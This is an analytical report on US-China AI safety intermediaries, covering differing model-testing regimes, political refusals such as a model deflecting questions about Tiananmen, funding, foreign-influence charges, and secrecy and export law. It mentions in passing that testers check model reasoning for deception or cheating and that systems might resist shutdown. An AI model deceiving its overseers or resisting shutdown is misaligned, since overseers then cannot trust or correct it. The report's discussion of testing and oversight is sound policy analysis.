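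In Chinese standards, rules on political content take up much of the space that Western tests give to physical dangers. A technical standard from the committee TC260 includes tests for bias, privacy violations and political control over what a model generates. An early draft also mentioned deception by AI and the production of biological weapons, but the first draft of the national standard based on the technical standard omitted such long-term risks. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026) from the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC) cites research which found that Chinese standards treat departures from Party-approved narratives as a "content security risk". When HRIC asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, what happened in China on 4 June 1989, the model avoided the question and suggested another topic, but it readily assessed Donald Trump.

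American government tests also cover political content, but score it in the opposite direction. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists censorship among the possible risks of using DeepSeek's models. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), CAISI found that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did. CAISI has since compared models by a "CCP alignment score", which measures how closely their answers follow the Chinese Communist Party.

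CAISI's chart includes GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Alibaba's Qwen. Refusing to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown could raise a model's score on a Chinese content test and lower it on an American one.

Shared terms such as "refusal rate" can hide this difference. In another invented case, a Chinese laboratory reports that a model refused 92% of harmful requests. Of the 1,000 requests in the test, 900 were politically forbidden and 100 concerned weapons or malware. The model refused 890 of the first group and 30 of the second. A British tester who used only the weapons and malware requests would report a refusal rate of 30%. Both figures are correct, and both testers would call their result a safety score.

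The same confusion can arise when testers read a model's written reasoning. CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model involved sensitive categories, which they called a "new type of content security risk". Western testers also read models' reasoning, but often to look for deception or cheating. An intermediary can prevent much of this confusion by asking for the test's categories and the number of items in each, which are usually safe to share.

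### Documented contacts between testers

The best-documented meeting on testing that an intermediary arranged took place in Singapore on 3 December 2024. Concordia AI held it with the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean organisation that develops testing tools. More than 20 researchers and other professionals from over six countries heard presentations on how different jurisdictions test AI, then discussed risks, methods, safeguards and monitoring in small groups. They thought formal testing standards might be premature but saw promise in developing open sets of tests together and in comparing which tools work best for which risks. The published summary names no participants, so it is unclear whether any came from a Western safety institute.

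Concordia AI's other recorded contacts had less to do with the practical work of testing. In autumn 2025 it held a workshop on AI and cybersecurity in Singapore with Nanyang Technological University and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. On 14 November it organised a meetup there with FAR.AI and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, where it presented its report on AI safety in Singapore. Its workshops on open-weight models, including the one with FAR.AI in Shanghai, dealt more directly with how to assess a model.

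Public evidence shows that intermediaries have brought people together to talk about testing, but there is little sign that those people have tested a model together. No intermediary appears to be on public record as having arranged a joint test between a Chinese evaluator and the British institute, METR or Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Such contacts may exist in private, since testers have good reasons not to advertise them.

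Many evaluation methods have spread between China and the West without an intermediary. The Shanghai laboratory uses Inspect, and CAICT's researchers cite German work on jailbreaks and Stanford's annual AI Index. CAISI has in turn tested Chinese models, running the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented computers and also assessing Z.AI's GLM-5.2. An intermediary adds most by passing on what publications tend to leave out, such as which approaches failed and why.

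Chinese institutions have recently proposed closer cooperation. At the first meeting of TC260's new AI safety group in March 2026, its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory, suggested exploring mutual recognition of test results. In July, CAICT launched an initiative in Geneva that calls on organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

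Pooling benchmarks is easier than mutual recognition, which requires each side to trust the other's elicitation as well as its questions. If the two teams in the invented example recognised each other's verdicts, a developer in a hurry would take its model to Team A.

### Secrecy, access and law

An intermediary can't report results that neither side releases. CAICT anonymises most of its results, and the American government's early-access scheme for frontier models relies on a classified process. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that secrecy around the government's evaluations invites suspicion of favouritism and gives no real assurance to people worried about safety, and a foreign tester has even less information than they do.

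Access to models is uneven too. When CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American closed models in 2026, it tested the American ones with their system-level safeguards disabled. CAISI's agreements with developers now extend to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but a laboratory in Shanghai could not expect the same help. It could repeat the tests of Kimi K3 but would have to take the results for the American models on trust. Chinese open-weight models are therefore the natural subject for a joint test.

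American and Chinese laws both restrict exchanges. BAAI is on the American Entity List, the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in 2026, and China introduced its own AI export controls that autumn. An intermediary would need legal advice before passing on software, model access or detailed technical help, and a small nonprofit may decide the risk isn't worth taking.

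Even friendly governments find it hard to decide what to share. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the two institutes should give the network some kinds of information, withhold others and judge the rest case by case. In early 2026, UK AISI still listed this as an open question for the network. An intermediary between rivals should expect to receive less than the network's members share with each other.

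Elicitation techniques are also risky to publish, because the abilities testers bring out in a model may become available to anyone who copies the technique. The British institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. Many experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum favoured publishing such techniques, but there was too little agreement to put them in the public tier. The Forum suggested that evaluators could instead publish general principles, such as the use of tools, and the number of hours they had spent on elicitation.

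An intermediary could pass on that kind of information fairly safely. If Team B told Team A only that it had worked for three weeks and allowed 20 times as many tokens, Team A would know that its score of 28 was probably too low, without learning how to reach 63. The teams could also practise together on harmless tasks. UK AISI found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%, so two laboratories could discover large differences in their methods without working on questions about weapons. Some of the skill would carry over to dangerous tasks, and the organisers would have to decide how much of this to accept.

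## Funding and the charges of bias and influence

Critics in the United States and China have accused people who promote AI safety of serving the rival country. These charges are general, and no congressional letter or major English-language investigation appears to accuse the Safe AI Forum or Concordia AI by name, though criticism in Chinese is harder to rule out. Some of the charges could still apply to the two organizations, and their funding is the obvious place to start checking.

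### Who pays

The Safe AI Forum's known donors are American foundations. The largest is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has long worked closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $1,167,513 to the forum for its work on AI policy. *University of Michigan scalable oversight research*, a page on Open Philanthropy's site, lists the same total.

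The David and Lucile Packard Foundation in California has paid for the dialogues themselves. The foundation's grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, each for 12 months. This brings the known grants to about $1.62 million, 72% of it from Open Philanthropy. The forum may have other donors. American charities must make their annual tax returns public but can usually leave out donors' names, so the donors' own records are the best evidence.

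The 2025 Packard grant came from a fund for special initiatives, and the 2026 grant from a programme called "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". Both paid for meetings of scientists about AI risks. But an official in Beijing who looked up the 2026 grant would find talks with Chinese scientists funded under the heading of democracy and rights, subjects on which Beijing deeply distrusts foreign donors.

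Open Philanthropy also gave $828,049 to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that published the guide to safety dialogues by Guest and colleagues. The same donor has therefore supported both the meetings and a think tank that advises people on how to run them. This is not improper, but it means that praise for the dialogues from the donor or groups it funds is weak evidence that they work.

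Concordia AI's income is harder to trace. The profile of Brian Tse by SCAI, the Singapore Conference on AI, doesn't mention who funds Concordia AI. Tse has described work that organisations commonly charge for, such as helping AI companies write safety frameworks, but that doesn't show who pays or how much. Concordia AI also tests models from 15 developers, and readers of the results would need to know if any of those developers were paying clients.

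American funding could also raise suspicion. If a foundation in California gave millions of dollars to a safety group in Beijing, Chinese officials might well see the grant as an attempt to buy influence over their AI policy.

Smaller intermediaries struggle to raise money. In *AI Governance Exchange (focus on China, AI safety), Seed Funding*, Sun asked for $20,000 to set up a nonprofit in Singapore. Sun presented Singapore as neutral ground for work that neither Chinese nor American organisations could do directly. Donors had given $12,365, which might pay for incorporation but would hardly cover the legal advice that an exchange between two rivals requires.

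### The charge of speaking for Beijing

Xue Lan of Tsinghua and the Beijing scientist Zeng Yi were two of the four panellists at Senator Bernie Sanders's meeting on Capitol Hill in April 2026. A month earlier, Sanders had introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres in the United States. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) presents the meeting as the culmination of a foreign influence campaign. The institute campaigns for American leadership in computing infrastructure, so it has a stake in the data centre debate.

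The institute based its case against the two scholars on their positions and their appearances in state media. Xue is a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, and chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. In February 2025 he argued on the state broadcaster CGTN that American chip restrictions had driven Chinese companies to innovate. Zeng wrote an article for *China Daily* in 2022 that used one of Xi Jinping's foreign policy slogans. The institute concluded that both had spent years following state media's English-language "playbook".

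This matters to the intermediaries because Xue and Zeng both signed the Beijing red lines, and Xue spoke at Concordia AI's forum in July 2026. Both have official ties that an American audience should know about, but the institute's evidence doesn't show that anyone told them what to say in Washington. Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip company Nvidia, has also argued that the chip controls backfired. The institute also wrongly placed Xue's CGTN interview less than three months before the Sanders meeting. The actual gap was 14 months, so the campaign was less tightly timed than the institute's account suggests.

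A better test is whether Chinese participants ever sign anything that would put China at a disadvantage. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang did so in London, where they accepted delays to some open-weight releases.

The charge is stronger when it concerns what the participants leave out. None of the five Beijing red lines mentions surveillance or censorship, and a statement that did would probably lose its Chinese signatures. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, reviewed about 30 Western AI ethics centres and found that only two had publicly condemned Chinese abuses of AI between 2020 and 2025. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. The two sides can still agree on extreme risks, but a joint statement on those risks does not show that they agree about AI in general.

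Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for inviting Chinese scientists. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Five months later Bessent was leading the American side in AI talks with China. Xue answered that the rivalry is real but the two countries should keep "safe zones" for cooperation on AI safety, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026).

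### Do the intermediaries overstate Chinese concern?

Tse's 2025 article in *Time* is the best text on which to test this charge. To show that China takes AI safety seriously, Tse pointed out that:

- Xi had chaired a Politburo study session on AI and warned of "unprecedented" risks
- the national emergency plan listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks
- regulators required safety assessments before the release of generative AI, and had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant products
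- China had issued more national AI standards in half a year than in the previous three years combined
- the number of technical papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year

This refutes the claim that China has no concern for AI safety in any sense of the term, but only the last item is clearly about the extreme risks that worry Western safety researchers. A "non-compliant" product may be unregistered or may produce forbidden political content, and the required assessments also deal largely with content. The article therefore benefits from the double meaning of *anquan*, which Concordia AI's staff handle much more carefully in their newsletter.

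Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank focused on competition with China. Lee accepts that China has a community of people who work on frontier risks, but finds that this community has far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. The State Council's "AI+" initiative aims for the adoption of AI agents and similar tools to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. For a Chinese developer, the most pressing danger is usually a regulatory violation over politically sensitive content, because that can end its business. Lee also sees little sign in the Chinese military's public doctrine that anyone there favours restraint.

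Chinese developers have provided little public evidence of their own safety work. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the AI safety commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit. SemiAnalysis found that Chinese companies publish safety results for very few of their models. This counts against a strong reading of Tse's headline, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously*, but companies may be doing safety work that they don't disclose. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results.

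China's leaders have moved closer to Tse's description since he wrote. According to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Xi's July 2026 speech contained his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but DigiChina found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about misaligned systems in the way the international safety community does. In September the cyberspace regulator's new governance framework recognised loss of control and AI-assisted biological risks. The *Qiushi* essay in November went further, warning about human survival, but jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and that it doesn't call for slowing down.

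Many people in China also find the Western fears remote. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes how Beijing might simply shut down a rogue AI, black out the internet and round up the people responsible. An official who trusts that plan can take AI regulation seriously and still see little need for research on systems that resist shutdown.

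Concordia AI's other publications are the best evidence against the charge of overstatement. Its newsletter carries discouraging news about Chinese priorities, and in August 2026 it announced a steep rise in risk indices, which would be an awkward result if its aim were to reassure foreigners. The charge has some merit against the *Time* article, which is advocacy, but little against the newsletter.

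### Good faith and the fear of a one-sided slowdown

Before the May 2026 summit, Chris McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He led American AI policy towards China at the National Security Council under Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations.

He estimated that China was eight months behind the United States in AI, and thinks its government fears falling further behind more than it fears a terrorist with a dangerous model. He argues that it therefore treats safety talks as a way to get technology. His main evidence is the 2024 meeting in Geneva, where Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. He adds that China has long distrusted arms control, partly because its leaders never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. He also doubts that anyone could verify limits on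 AI, even if Beijing accepted them.

McGuire would continue talks but confine them to safety and combine them with much tighter export controls, which he thinks could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. In his view, China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides. He rejects both loosening the controls in the hope of goodwill and waiting for a disaster to change minds.

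Later events fit McGuire's forecast fairly well, as neither government accepted limits on its AI development in September 2026. His remedy is less certain to work, because a government under heavier pressure might negotiate but might also spend more on catching up. His only precedent for a government changing its mind is a nuclear crisis that frightened both sides.

McGuire was writing about governments, and part of his argument applies less to unofficial talks, because a professor at an IDAIS meeting can't trade away export controls. He also accepts that both countries have an interest in keeping biological weapons out of terrorists' hands, which is one of the main subjects of the London statement. Someone who agreed with him entirely could still support the London meeting, as long as nobody mistook the signatures for promises by the Chinese government.

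The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, thinks China strongly favours international arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. It says American companies would obey a treaty because American courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. The institute compares the cheating it expects with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements.

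This is hard to reconcile with McGuire's view that China is extremely unlikely to accept meaningful limits. It also fits poorly with events in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed slowing AI development and Beijing attacked the idea. If China planned to lure American companies into a slowdown, it passed up a good opportunity. But Amodei also wanted to keep the chip controls, so Beijing's refusal doesn't show how it would respond to better terms.

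The joint texts set the same rules for both countries, but those rules can affect them unequally even if both comply. The country with the most capable models would reach the London statement's cyber thresholds first, so American companies would probably face the first delays. Rules on open-weight releases would mostly affect Chinese companies. Neither side could be sure in advance which burden would be heavier, which may be why scientists find such a package easier to sign than governments would.

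### Passing on know-how

The Human Rights Foundation's complaint about academic research could also apply to joint safety work. The foundation found that Chinese laboratories rarely appear as direct recipients of Western grants and so avoid due diligence checks, yet gain knowledge by writing papers with the grant recipients. It wants mandatory human rights checks and fuller disclosure.

The paper on safeguards for AI research by Clymer and colleagues fits this description in form. Staff of the American-funded Safe AI Forum wrote it with researchers at Chinese institutions, including a state-backed laboratory. Its content is less worrying because anyone can read it and its advice is about supervising AI agents and protecting models from theft. Unpublished conversations carry more risk, especially those about elicitation.

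Chinese companies that want American know-how have much more productive sources than safety workshops. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of running 16 million exchanges with its Claude model through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). This practice, called "distillation," is used to train one model on another's answers.

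Nextgov also mentions China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which American analysts often cite because it requires domestic companies to assist state intelligence work. The law covers organisations and citizens generally, so it would apply to Concordia AI's Beijing staff and to every Chinese scientist at an IDAIS meeting. There is no public sign that anyone has used it against them. But Western participants can't rule that out, and the sensible precaution is to tell Chinese counterparts only what they are willing to let the Chinese state know.

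Former American officials reply that information flows in both directions. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, who called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation". She said Americans need it to see where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed, and that without it they would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

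Chu was defending official talks, but the argument applies at least as well to unofficial ones, where scientists discuss technical problems more freely. It answers American hawks effectively, but it also matches what Chinese security officers suspect, so an intermediary that used it in Washington to justify its work could lose its partners in Shanghai.

### Covert accounts and the foreign agents law

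OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a separate kind of activity, by two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China and that the company had banned. One group generated comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. The other criticised American tariffs, and its operators told the model to leave Xi out and include only Trump. They also had links to a network of apparently fake accounts that spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI, which needs data centres and was itself a target, found no evidence that the data centre campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

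These operators hid who they were, while the signatories of a dialogue statement publish their names and employers. The subjects differ too, since electricity prices and tariffs have little to do with tests for dangerous capabilities. Someone could object to both activities, but evidence of the covert operation is not evidence about the dialogues.

American politicians have nevertheless begun to treat foreign influence on AI as one problem. In June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate a campaign against data centres that he linked to Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai (Nomani, 2026, *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*). On 21 July six Republican members of the House followed with a letter to the acting attorney general (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). They cited the Bitcoin Policy Institute and OpenAI and asked, among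 other things, whether any organisation lobbying or publicly advocating on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as a foreign agent. They did not mention the Safe AI Forum or Concordia AI.

The law they had in mind is the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. Broadly, it applies to people in the United States who try to influence American policy or public opinion at the request, or under the direction or control, of a "foreign principal". They have to register with the Justice Department and disclose the relationship. A foreign principal can be a private organisation as well as a government. One of the act's exemptions covers academic and scientific work, but not political activity.

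Little in the Safe AI Forum's known record suggests that it would have to register as a foreign agent. Its known donors are American, and organising a meeting with a Chinese institute is different from acting under the institute's direction. The forum might have to register if a Chinese partner asked it to lobby Congress against chip controls.

Concordia AI is in a different position because it is a foreign organisation. An American consultant whom it hired to change US policy might have to register, even if the Chinese government had no part in the arrangement. The reported events of its autumn 2026 visit were mainly briefings and conferences, with no reported lobbying of Congress. Still, its staff discussed whether the two countries might slow AI development, and explaining a policy can be hard to distinguish from promoting it. A careful organisation would get legal advice before such a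 trip.

Registration would probably be very damaging to an intermediary, even though it isn't an accusation of wrongdoing. American companies would hesitate to invite a registered agent of a Chinese organisation to brief their staff on any subject.

### The Chinese charge that safety talk is containment

Chinese officials and state media have mostly criticised the US government and American AI companies, and have not criticised the intermediaries. They mainly complain that Americans use safety as a reason to hold China back.

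In a September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that slowing AI development worldwide would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on advanced chips. On 14 September, China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Lim, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, 2026). The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" for AI and objected to its containment measures (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026).

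The complaint is partly right, since a single essay called for China to cooperate and for Washington to keep China behind. But that doesn't make the warning about AI insincere. Amodei evidently believes both that the technology is dangerous and that an authoritarian government shouldn't lead in it, and those beliefs are compatible.

State media had made similar complaints that summer. In *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, published in *China Daily*, Wang and Zhang (2026) criticized an American government demand that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and compared the demand to Cold War tactics. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it took the models offline worldwide. In August, *Washington's acute AI paradox* (China Daily, 2026) described American policy as containment through limits on chips, chipmaking and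 cloud computing.

A Chinese critic could extend the argument to the Safe AI Forum, because American foundations fund it and the London statement's proposals would delay the open-weight releases on which Chinese companies have built much of their foreign business. The forum could reasonably reply that the main proposals in its statements don't include export controls and that two of China's best-known computer scientists have convened the dialogues from the start. It also takes no money from AI companies, according to IDAIS.

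Some well-connected people in China also support such talks. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing in September 2026 that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI. An article on the website of Tsinghua CISS, the security centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, lists the International Dialogues among the forums where experts have already discussed many of the technical questions. Its author thinks the remaining obstacles are mainly political, and asks both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before official talks. He or she suggests starting with misuse, for example through a voluntary list of unacceptable AI cyber activities. The centre has its own dialogue to promote, but it would hardly have published a favourable mention of the International Dialogues if officials regarded them as an American plot.

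Western warnings about AI often reach Chinese readers in a form less likely to offend them. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined 61 Chinese sources that discussed prominent Western essays on AI and classed 85% as neutral in tone. Only 43% mentioned US–China competition, and the sources tended to soften or omit passages that named China or the Communist Party as an adversary. This probably makes it easier for Chinese readers to consider the safety arguments on their merits, but it also leaves them unprepared when a foreign ministry spokesman quotes the missing passages.

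### Foreign money and state secrets in Chinese law

China's law on foreign nongovernmental organisations took effect in January 2017. A foreign charity or think tank that wants to work in mainland China has two main options. It can register an office with the police, which requires an approved Chinese body as its sponsor, or work through a Chinese partner that files each temporary activity with the authorities. Chinese organisations may not accept funding for activities if it comes from a foreign group that has done neither. Separate rules cover exchanges between universities and scientific institutes.

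The Safe AI Forum held its Shanghai dialogue with two Chinese research institutes, so either the partner route or the rules on scientific exchange could have covered it. Either way, the Chinese partner takes a risk for its foreign guest and can withdraw if the political climate changes. The law also makes it difficult for an American foundation without an approved presence in China to fund a safety group in Beijing. Such groups may therefore turn to fees and domestic funding, which leave them more dependent on Chinese companies and the state.

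Chinese secrecy law affects what people say in meetings. A 2023 revision extended the counter-espionage law to documents and data related to "national security and interests", a phrase with no clear limit. A revision of the state secrets law that took effect in May 2024 added rules on "work secrets", meaning official information that isn't a state secret but could cause harm if leaked.

Suppose a researcher at a state-backed laboratory has found that a Chinese model can attack industrial control systems, and a foreign colleague asks about it over dinner. The researcher can't easily tell whether the unpublished result falls under one of these laws, and a wrong guess could lead to prison. It is safer to repeat what the laboratory has already published. An intermediary that talks to many such people will hear plenty about finished work and official positions but little about failures. Its picture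 of Chinese AI safety can be biased even if everyone is honest.

American policy also discourages contact. According to an article on Fudan University's website, one professor returned to China after a long career abroad partly because Western countries were refusing visas to Chinese doctoral students. The article describes academic visits between the two countries as "tricky and sensitive".

### What the safeguards can fix

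An intermediary can reduce suspicion by disclosing its income, taking money from several sources and publishing its methods. FAR.AI, the Safe AI Forum's former fiscal sponsor, has written policies on the first two.

*We are committed to transparency*, a page on FAR.AI's website, provides its tax returns for 2022 to 2024 and its policy on consulting for AI developers. FAR.AI charges these companies but promises to disclose what share of its revenue comes from them. It also keeps the right to publish what it learns, apart from confidential information, and has turned down contracts that would have restricted this. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters.

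| Safeguard | Safe AI Forum | Concordia AI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of income | Two donors list their grants | Unclear who pays | Publishes tax returns; promises to disclose share of revenue from AI developers |
| Mixed funding | One donor gave 72% of the known total | Unclear | Several main donors |
| Published methods | Publishes statements and signatories, but not discussions | Uses mostly public benchmarks; readers can check the newsletter against Chinese sources | Keeps the right to publish findings from consulting work |

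The Safe AI Forum's funding is easier to assess than Concordia AI's, but its methods are harder to assess. IDAIS discussions are private, so readers of the statements have to rely more on the reputations of the people who signed them.

Concordia AI could address the most obvious question about its impartiality by publishing the shares of its income that come from AI developers, governments and foreign donors, and by naming any client whose models it tests. FAR.AI's consulting policy could serve as a model. However, a full list of American donors could cause trouble for Concordia AI in Beijing, and a full list of Chinese government contracts could cause trouble in Washington. Publishing only the percentages would tell readers most of what they need without exposing individual donors.

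Mixed funding helps answer the charge of bias only if the donors differ in outlook. Coefficient Giving supports both the Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI because it considers advanced AI a potentially serious danger. Adding more donors who share that belief would protect the forum if one of them withdrew, but it wouldn't answer critics who think the danger is exaggerated. The forum would have to invite some of those critics to a dialogue and publish their dissent alongside the statement.
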